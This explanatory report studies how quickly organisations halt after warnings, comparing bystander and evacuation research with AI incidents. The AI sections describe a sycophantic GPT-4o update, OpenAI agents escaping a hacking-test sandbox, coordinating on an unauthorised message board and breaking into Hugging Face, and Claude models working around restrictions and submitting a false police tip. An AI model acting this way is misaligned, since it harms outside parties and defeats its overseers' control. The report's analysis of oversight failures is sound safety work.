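The number of players in the game could affect whether anyone helps. Helping leaves a player with $0.50 for certain. Refusing leaves the player with $1 if somebody else helps and nothing if nobody does. Suppose all the players care only about money and each helps with the same probability, *p*. With *n* players, each is indifferent between helping and refusing when the chance that nobody else helps, (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, equals one half. With two players, each helps 50% of the time, and the manager gets no help 25% of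 the time. With five players, each helps only 16% of the time, and the manager gets no help 42% of the time. This prediction applies to selfish players who cannot talk to each other. A development team can talk, but five people who receive an alert while working in different places face much the same problem.

People are less likely to leave it to others to act when they feel personally involved. Chekroun and Brauer (2002) had actors draw graffiti in a shopping-centre lift and throw a plastic bottle into the bushes of a small neighbourhood park. People considered both acts equally wrong but felt more personally affected by the litter in the park. Bystanders were less likely to object to the graffiti when others were present, but the presence of others had no such effect in the park.

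### What bystanders do in the street

Outside the laboratory, somebody usually steps in. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster for *Would I be Helped?*. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation, for instance by standing between the two people or pulling an aggressor away. Most bystanders still did not intervene, since on average about 16 were present and nearly four stepped in.

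Somebody was more likely to act when more bystanders were present. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. If the chance was already 80% (odds of 4 to 1), one more bystander would raise it to about 81.5%. The study found no significant difference in the likelihood of intervention between the three cities, although people in central Cape Town feel much less safe than people in the other two.

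The 90.9% figure counts even a calming gesture as intervention. But the footage had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who only shouted at the aggressor to stop. Most of the cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The study did not compare people in groups with people alone, so it does not contradict the laboratory finding that each person is less likely to help when others are present. Philpot and colleagues describe that finding as well replicated, though a 2011 review of the experiments found that the effect is weaker when people think a situation is dangerous.

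British researchers also repeated part of the smoke experiment for television, with a smoke alarm ringing. A person alone got up to investigate, but people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were. One of the researchers told Grace that people were always slower to act in groups, even groups without actors. The team never wrote up its results, so this claim rests only on the researcher's memory.

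The street footage and the smoke experiment are compatible because a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent could be steam. Bystanders can tell that two people are hitting each other without checking how others react. Ambiguous warnings about AI are more like the smoke, since a rise in complaints about a model could be the result of a sale. The reassuring figures from the street therefore probably do not apply until the danger is obvious.

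### The dispute about fire alarms and AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a broader conclusion from the smoke experiment in his essay *Bystander Apathy*. He wrote that when a group is larger, both the group as a whole and each person in it are less likely to act. The street footage shows that this is not true in general. In 2017 he used the experiment to explain why people were slow to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

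Yudkowsky argued that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people who would sit through the smoke will leave when they hear the alarm. If they stayed because a fire seemed unlikely, the alarm should have less effect than the smoke. He concluded that people hold back because they worry about what others will think. An alarm removes this worry by making it common knowledge that it is time to go, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too.

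Yudkowsky argued that AGI will never produce such a signal, because people will be able to dispute the meaning of every advance until the end. Even the people closest to a technology can think it is far away shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky accepted that experts who predict a long wait are sometimes right, but argued that they feel equally sure at the time whether they are right or wrong. These two examples do not show how often experts are wrong in this way.

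Grace accepts that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but rejects this account of alarms because people often ignore alarms. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm sat and waited to be told what to do, then left quickly when a fire warden told them to. Grace also collected social media posts about alarms that people had ignored, including one during a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal. These posts cannot show how often people ignore alarms, and a reader pointed out that some of the alarms may have been drills.

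An alarm creates common knowledge that it is time to leave only if each person is sure that everyone else understands it that way. Anyone who has seen a roomful of people ignore an alarm cannot be sure of that.

Grace guesses that alarms mostly help by reaching people who haven't noticed the fire, often because they are asleep. For people who are awake and hesitating, an alarm provides a reason to act that doesn't depend on their own judgement. Somebody who gets up because they think they smell smoke may seem nervous, but getting up for an alarm seems sensible. An alarm can also make staying unpleasant, because of the noise or the prospect of an argument with the building's management. And it can hold people to an earlier decision if they have already said they would leave when it rang.

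On this view, concern usually grows without any single decisive signal. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says they can, and a third goes to look. Grace gives historical examples. Small groups of scientists were already worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory and several countries banned the chemicals. Similarly, a few researchers' unease about genetic engineering led to the Asilomar conference on its safety, despite opposition from other scientists.

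The same process can make concern fade. Grace was once in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about bombs, but nobody discussed the possibility seriously, and they changed the subject. Grace stayed worried and looked for information on a phone without telling them.

The best reply came from a reader who agreed that most dangers have no natural alarm but thought this was a serious problem. Somebody has to make the effort to set up a signal that everyone will recognise. The reader argued that without one, people often coordinate too late, as they did over COVID-19, the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and climate change.

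These cases weaken Grace's confidence in gradual escalation, although both sides chose their examples and neither counted how often the process works. The lack of a shared signal may also not have been the main failure in the Challenger case. Engineers argued against the launch the night before, but managers overruled them, and a warning that everyone has heard does not help if the person in charge rejects it.

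### What each view implies for a halt

Yudkowsky was writing about whether the world would take AGI seriously. A team deciding whether to halt one AI system has an easier task, because everyone involved can usually join the same call. Someone on the call can create common knowledge by reading the complaints aloud and asking each person for an estimate.

He also suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone already agreed on the probability of danger and the right response to it. A supervisor who sees a 20% chance of a serious fault could ask, "If our policy were to pause at 20%, would I still want more evidence?" If the answer is no, the hesitation comes from concern about colleagues' reactions, and further milling will use up time without resolving that concern.

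Grace's account suggests making it easier to express mild concern early. People could discuss a worry with one colleague before raising it in front of a whole department. A developer could also give staff figures to point to, such as a daily count of complaints, so they don't have to rely on a feeling. Grace recommends building alarms by choosing measurable results in advance and agreeing on the precautions that should follow. Grace also suggests giving someone in the company a fire warden's authority to stop a project.

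The two views lead to different decisions when several employees are uneasy but no measurement has changed. Yudkowsky's argument implies that they should decide on the evidence they have, since a clearer sign may never come. Grace's implies that they should say they are worried, look for more evidence and see whether the concern grows. That was workable for the ozone layer, where the harm developed over decades, but it is riskier with a system already in use. If it takes four rounds of discussion, each lasting a day, to persuade somebody who can order a halt, an assistant that gives 30 wrong refund answers an hour will give 2,880 in that time.

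## How long have AI developers taken to halt, and what were they doing meanwhile?

AI developers have taken between a few hours and nearly two months to start a halt after a first warning. In the longest delays, either someone had looked into a warning and decided that work could continue, or the warning had not reached the people who could have acted on it. People were not spending that time arguing about whether to stop. Most of these timings come from the companies themselves, and some are accurate only to the nearest day or week.

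### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks and how staff withdrew it.

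OpenAI checks an update in several ways before release. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests look mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause. Experienced staff also talk to the new version in what they call a "vibe check". A small number of users then try it in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version.

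The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease alone, but released it because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

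The first warning therefore came before the release, and the people in charge knew about it. They also had the A/B test as a second source, which is what people look for when they are milling. But an A/B test was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating.

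A second source of evidence helps only if its result would have been different had the danger been real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the testers' unease raised the chance of a serious fault to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If good ratings are four times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one, a favourable A/B test lowers the odds to 1 to 12, or about 8%. If users rate a flattering model as highly as a sound one, the test provides no evidence about this fault and the chance is still 25%.

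The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday they were convinced that something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They began the rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

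Interpreting the warnings took about two days, and deciding on the stopgap took less than one. The rollback took roughly a fifth of the five days between the start of the release and the return of the old version, a larger share than in the refund assistant example, where engineers needed only an hour. The stopgap took effect more than a day before the rollback was complete, which is a good reason to have a smaller halt ready while engineers prepare a full one.

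Of these cases, the weekend comes closest to documented milling, since staff had a warning and looked for more information. But OpenAI did not say when the first complaints reached staff, or whether staff were following up on the testers' unease or doing what they did after every release. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind within a year, and it did not announce this one because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. That familiarity may have made a vague objection easier to set aside, but attachment to routine is only an inference here.

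### The July 2026 incident, decision by decision

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report, cited here as OpenAI, and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both describe what staff knew and decided in the two months before they stopped the tests.

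Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and found that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. Work continued, and more than a month later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know the message board existed.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

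Late on 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought down an internal service that supplied them with software. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' access credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and brought a rebuilt version online early the next morning. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

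Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the agents' message board, so one symptom disappeared before the leaders understood what it meant. The agents had a new board by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious use of internal accounts. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they connected OpenAI's own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

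The work of 5 and 6 July was, loosely speaking, a quick halt. As in the Microsoft incidents, a service had failed and clearly needed repair. Staff treated the problem largely as a compromised service. They repaired the service and resumed testing while the agents that had compromised it were still in use. The people who approved the restart had fixed the faults they knew about and may have thought carefully about whether that was enough, so attributing the restart to routine is an inference.

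### Why 22 days in June and July, but hours on 19 July?

The alert of 19 July came 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The break-in at Hugging Face began between the two, 14 days after the first alert. Responders began stopping the runs within 5 hours and 34 minutes of the second alert.

However, unlike a hesitating office worker, the staff who received the alert in June investigated it and apparently concluded quickly that the run could go on. Faster deliberation would only have brought them to the same conclusion sooner. Very little of the 22 days that followed can have been milling over that alert, because they thought they had dealt with it.

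Responders drew a different conclusion from the second alert than from the first. Better detection does not explain the difference either, because both alerts came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool, and responders investigated both and traced them to the same test.

One likely reason is that a hacking test offers an innocent explanation for an alert about hacking. The June activity could have looked like approved work. OpenAI did not give the on-call staff's reasons, so this is a guess. By 19 July that explanation would have been less convincing, because responders had dealt with a serious compromise only two weeks before and the suspicious accounts had more power over OpenAI's systems.

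Outside news may also have made OpenAI's security staff more watchful than usual. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had already been in touch about it by 19 July. OpenAI said it saw no sign at that point that its own alert was connected to the incident. Several things changed between the two alerts, and with only two to compare, there is no way to measure how much each change contributed.

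The evidence is better that OpenAI's staff did not combine what they knew. A team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and responders found the message board again in June. Eight days later, the leaders handling the compromised service still did not know about the board. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident, and has since written clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern.

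At OpenAI, different people saw different signs at different times. This is closer to the example of the three engineers who each noticed a separate oddity than to the smoke-filled room, where all the students could see the same smoke. Nothing published suggests that worried staff kept quiet because their colleagues seemed relaxed. If someone had listed the May sighting, the June alert and the July compromise on one page, the restart on 7 July would have been harder to justify.

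OpenAI has also tested its newer monitoring system, which examines the models' written reasoning, and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff already had an earlier warning from the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The newer system's warning might have been harder to explain away, but OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the test was easier than detecting an unfamiliar problem would have been.

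A halt on 27 June might still not have prevented the break-in. If staff had stopped the run, repaired the most obvious weakness and restarted two days later, they would have done roughly what they did in July. A pause gives staff time to find a cause, but the people who order it have to know enough to look for the right one.

The response on 19 July also took longer than five and a half hours, which is only the time until responders began to stop the runs. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity. The company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July staff shut down one more copy from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. Halting the models therefore took ten days, compared with a few hours to decide to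 halt the test. An organisation that runs many copies of a model needs to know where they all are before it can be sure that it has stopped them.

Damage occurred even in the first few hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the incident exposed 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI's own timeline puts the exposure at 14:43 on 19 July, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, when responders were presumably still investigating. The investigation is documented, so responders certainly sought some information, but OpenAI did not describe who consulted whom or which finding persuaded them to act.

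### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

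The police system had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents to be minimal. Even so, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Those two months cover both detection and reporting, so Anthropic took at most two months to notice. Milling cannot explain any of the delay before anyone noticed, because nobody at the company had a warning to discuss. The first record of the problem was in a police inbox, where it looked like junk. This is the case in which a better detector would have helped most.

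The dates overlap with those of another halt. In August, Anthropic was already restricting its training because of other unauthorised actions, while the tip was still undetected or unreported. A company can respond vigorously to one warning and still miss a similar one.

### The training pauses of August 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each piece of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, revealed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

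The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI slowed down because of the July incident and because of preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's own policy calls Critical. It reached that view of Astra on 7 August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown the same day. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

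OpenAI did not publish the start date of the two-week pause. If the pause was over when the company announced it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, within 16 days of the alert on 19 July. It also began before the company had settled its view of Astra, so the July incident must have been the main reason for that pause, whatever part Astra played in the longer delays.

These halts were expensive. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Forlini cites outside experts who estimated the computing cost of investigating the incident alone at $4 million to $15 million. Costs this large give managers a reason to hesitate regardless of how they read the evidence.

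Anthropic's pause became known later. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside testing environment meant to be closed had mistakenly been connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for both sets of tests.

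OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests of them. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed when the company described the pause on 31 August (the date is from ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*).

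Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. That makes it less likely that teams return just because a few weeks have passed without incident. OpenAI's restart on 7 July might have benefited from a similar condition, such as requiring an explanation of why the agents had been communicating.

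Neither company has published enough about its discussions to show whether staff milled before these pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry attributed the pauses directly to an open letter. In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Such a letter could work like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, by showing each company that its rivals' staff were worried too. But the incidents alone are enough to explain the pauses, and a shared concern could have produced both the letter and the pauses.

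Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism applies especially to Anthropic, which had committed to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. The company weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios.

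### A release withheld and a training run postponed

On 28 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision applied to one version and set no date for a later release.

OpenAI had doubts about both GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but it held back only Astra. After the 2025 rollback, it had promised to block launches when testers raised concerns about a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good. Holding Astra back would show that the company had learned to take such concerns seriously only if the evidence against Astra was as vague as it had been for GPT-4o. If Astra had clearly failed a safety test, the decision would have been much easier.

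Anthropic's announcement of 30 November concerned an earlier stage, before a model is trained. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic planned to use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

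The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, but Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them exaggerated.

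If Amodei's account is right, there was no first warning, so there is no delay between warning and halt to measure. Anthropic had decided that its next model required better security and alignment than the company then had. This is more like a family moving off a flood plain than one fleeing a flood. It avoids having to interpret an ambiguous warning, but it does not show how quickly Anthropic would respond to one.

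Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay postpones as much progress on such tasks as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News. The company had been public for only eleven days and the essay covered much else, so this is weak evidence that halts cost developers little money. It does count against the idea that investors will always punish halts.

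### Which halts become public

These cases are not a representative sample of how developers respond to warnings. A company has little reason to publicize a test that it paused within ten minutes only to find nothing wrong, or a warning that it ignored without consequences. The public learned of several of these cases only after they had affected outsiders, including ChatGPT's users and Hugging Face. The average delay across these cases would therefore be a poor guide to how long developers usually take to halt.

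Companies also choose when to disclose a halt. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July, so anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had needed to stop.

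Hindsight also distorts the accounts. The advice of 27 June looks like a serious mistake because everyone now knows what happened next. Suppose the on-call staff had received 40 alerts from hacking tests that spring and had been right to let 39 of the runs continue. An incident report would describe the fortieth as if it had been the only one. To judge whether the staff were careless, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless and how much disruption stopping for all of them would have caused.

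OpenAI's technical report states that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, has "should have". The difference may be accidental, but the company had reason to choose its words carefully. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also investigated the incident, but they concentrated on the models' behaviour, so the history of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided still comes mainly from the company itself.

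The table uses the four stages of halt delay. A dash means there are no usable dates, and "documented" means a company described the behaviour, even if it did not call it milling.

| Case | Noticing | Interpreting | Deciding | Carrying out | Milling or attachment to routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' unease known before release | About 2 days after release | Less than a day | Stopgap the same night; rollback about 24 hours | Watching and gathering feedback documented; routine inferred |
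| OpenAI's agents, sighting around 26 May 2026 | A team saw the activity; leaders did not know of it by 5 July | — | No halt | None | Neither documented |
| Same agents, alert of 27 June | Same day | Apparently short | Staff advised against a halt | None | Investigation documented; treating hacking as normal inferred |
| Same agents, service failure of 4 July | Less than a day | Within a day | Within a day | Service offline on 5 July; tests resumed on 7 July | Return to routine inferred |
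| Same agents, alert of 19 July | Included in the next figure | 5 hours 34 minutes, with noticing and deciding | Included in the previous figure | New test runs blocked by 20 July; last known model copy stopped on 29 July | Investigation documented |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Up to 2 months, including reporting | — | — | Internet access suspended for internal evaluations | Neither documented |
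| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | — | — | Within about 16 days of the 19 July alert, including earlier stages | Paused for 2 weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Neither documented |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | — | — | — | Riskier training paused for several weeks | Neither documented |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | — | — | — | Release withheld | Neither documented |
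| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No warning, by the company's account | Not applicable | — | Pre-training delayed by at least 6 weeks | Not applicable |

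## Does evidence about evacuees apply to people who run AI systems?

Evidence about evacuees applies only partly to AI developers. Trained emergency officials also look for confirmation before they act on a warning, so this behavior, called milling, is not limited to members of the public caught by surprise. But evacuees mostly decide for themselves and their families, while a developer decides for customers and strangers, and pays for the halt. An official deciding whether to order an evacuation is a closer parallel. Research on engineers, pilots and managers also identifies causes of delay that evacuees rarely face.

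### Evacuees, officials and developers

| | Evacuee | Official who can order an evacuation | Developer who can halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if the response is late | The evacuee and family | Mostly residents | Mostly users and outsiders |
| Who pays for a needless response | The evacuee | Residents and businesses, though the official may get the blame | Mostly the company, and customers who rely on the model |
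| Training | Usually none | Usually some | Usually technical |
| How often warnings arrive | Rarely | Fairly regularly | Often daily |

Leaving home ahead of a hurricane is expensive, whereas an office worker who walks downstairs for a false alarm loses only a few minutes. In *Local Emergency Management Agencies' Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making and Population Warning*, Chen, Yeates and colleagues asked householders in coastal counties what would discourage them from evacuating. Of the 676 who answered, 57% mentioned the cost of travel, 53% traffic jams and 24% lost income. AI developers, like these householders, have reasons to avoid responding needlessly. The bigger difference is that an evacuee who waits too long usually bears the risk personally, while a developer imposes much of it on other people.

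Like people who run AI systems, officials who issue warnings impose risk on others and have to turn specialists' uncertain reports into a yes or a no. Mileti and Peek (2000) list what an official has to settle after the first report: whom else to involve, whether the risk justifies a warning, how to send it and what people should do. An engineer with a worrying alert has to settle similar questions, ending with whether to roll back the system or impose a smaller restriction.

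The comparison with evacuation does not hold for financial incentives. A company that halts an AI system can lose the revenue it brings in, and can lose customers to competitors that keep theirs running. A county does not earn revenue from residents who stay at home, or lose them to a neighbouring county that evacuates later.

### How long officials take to warn people

In February 2017, after heavy rain, water poured over the emergency spillway at Oroville Dam in California for the first time since the dam was built. By about 2 p.m. on Sunday the 12th, geologists feared that erosion would undermine the spillway and release a wave up to 30 feet high. People at the top of the dam discussed when to call it an emergency and who had the power to do so.

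The sheriff of Butte County, just below the dam, thought the incident was nearly over and planned to take the rest of the day off. On the way home, the sheriff stopped at the command post to thank the staff and was there when the news arrived. At a meeting that began at 3:30, a dam safety official estimated that the erosion would reach the spillway in about an hour. The sheriff asked, "Can anyone here give me a reason not to evacuate?" Nobody gave one, and at about 3:50 the sheriff decided to evacuate.

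Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, reconstructed the delay in three counties. The figures are minutes.

| County | From notification to decision | From decision to first public alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butte | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Yuba | 45 | 48 | 93 |
| Sutter | 50 | 13 | 63 |

In Butte County, carrying out the decision took longer than making it. Nobody had written a message in advance, which probably added 15 to 20 minutes. About half of the estimated hour had passed when the alert went out. Yuba County's alert system malfunctioned, but Yuba and Sutter counties were further downstream and had more time.

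Butte County's 51-minute delay is counted from when the sheriff heard the news. Counted from 2 p.m., when the geologists became concerned, the delay was 2 hours and 21 minutes. For the first 90 minutes of that, the sheriff, who could order an evacuation, didn't know there was anything to decide. The delay would have been longer if the sheriff had gone straight home. The spillway held, so no one died because of the delay.

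These officials were fairly quick. Sorenson and Mileti (1988), in *Warning and evacuation*, concluded from earlier studies that emergency organisations can usually issue a warning in about three to four hours. Hurricanes give officials more time, and how long they wait varies widely. Lehman, Lindell and colleagues (2020), in *Community Response to Hurricane Threat*, found that nearly 30% of local jurisdictions told people to evacuate before the National Hurricane Center issued its hurricane warning, while 5% waited more than 25 hours after it.

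Formal approval accounts for only a small part of such long waits. Chen and colleagues also surveyed 44 local emergency agencies in hurricane-prone areas. Half expected to get approval for an evacuation warning within 30 minutes, and 90% within an hour. Only one agency said its staff could issue the warning without consulting the chief executive. About a fifth of the agencies invited took part, and their estimates of how long approval would take may be optimistic.

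### Why officials wait

Officials delay public alerts partly because they are milling (seeking more information before they act). For *Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents*, Bernfeld (2020) interviewed 15 US emergency managers about what delays or prevents an alert. In all 13 interviews (three managers shared one), managers mentioned the time needed to check whether a threat was real. In two, they named their own milling as a cause of delay.

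Bernfeld's interviews with managers are the best evidence that milling affects trained people as well as evacuees, but the evidence is thin. Bernfeld found most of the managers through personal contacts and asked them specifically about obstacles, so the interviews show which causes of delay managers recognise but not how much time each one takes.

The managers disagreed about how sure they needed to be before issuing an alert. Some would issue one based on an unconfirmed report and say so in the alert. Others wanted a second report or a trusted person at the scene. Experience could mislead managers, because those who had seen a similar incident might expect the new one to develop the same way. Commanders may also hold back an alert because they believe they can contain the problem themselves.

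Organisations also cause delays. Managers told Bernfeld about unclear thresholds, several layers of approval and alerts that arrived at night. Even dispatchers with the training and authority to send an alert sometimes rang a more experienced manager first. Sorensen and Mileti found that none of the three counties at Oroville had written thresholds for ordering an evacuation based on conditions at the dam. They thought this had probably made the decision take longer, though three counties are too few to measure the effect.

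Officials also worry about doing harm or being blamed. Bernfeld's managers mentioned damage to their careers, public anger and death threats after an alert. CBS News found at least a dozen US disasters in a decade in which officials sent alerts too late or not at all. In Sonoma County, California, the head of emergency management decided against a widespread alert during a deadly wildfire because it might cause chaos and hinder the response. Of Chen and colleagues' agencies, 25% said they considered the risk of an unnecessary evacuation, but only 9% said they considered the cost to businesses. Officials may be reluctant to admit that money matters, but if the 9% figure is roughly right, they hesitate for long periods even without much commercial pressure.

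Some delays come from waiting for a better forecast. Planetizen's *Hurricane Ian* cites a New York Times report that in 2022, officials in Lee County, Florida, ordered an evacuation a day late because of forecasts of the storm's path. At least 54 people died in the county, but the death toll does not show how many people would have left in time if the order had come earlier.

### When nobody agrees on the first warning

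During the Eaton Fire in January 2025, Los Angeles County officials sent evacuation alerts to west Altadena at 3:25 a.m. The county's published review contains three possible starting points for the delay. Fire staff in the field recalled suggesting a wide evacuation shortly before midnight, about three and a half hours before the alerts, but their commanders did not remember this. The first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue, which divides west Altadena from east Altadena, was at 12:55 a.m. At 2:18 a.m., 67 minutes before the alerts, a crew reported by radio that the fire front was moving west. Commanders gave the order to send the alerts at about 3 a.m., so interpreting and deciding took roughly 40 of those 67 minutes.

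The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) describes an investigation, commissioned by the department, that found no delay. The investigation measured from the radio report, and a newly found text message indicated that the discussion before midnight had been about a different town. But FSRI's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025) describes a state-commissioned report that found the fire had been moving towards west Altadena, where eighteen people died, earlier than officials believed.

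The investigators partly disagree about what commanders could reasonably have known. OpenAI's delay in July 2026 raises the same problem, because it lasted either a few hours or nearly two months, depending on which sign counts as the first warning.

### Challenger and the damage that came to seem normal

Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a fatal accident. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked, "When do you want me to launch –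 next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. The sheriff at Oroville instead asked for a reason not to evacuate. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision can depend on whether people must justify taking a precaution or not taking it.

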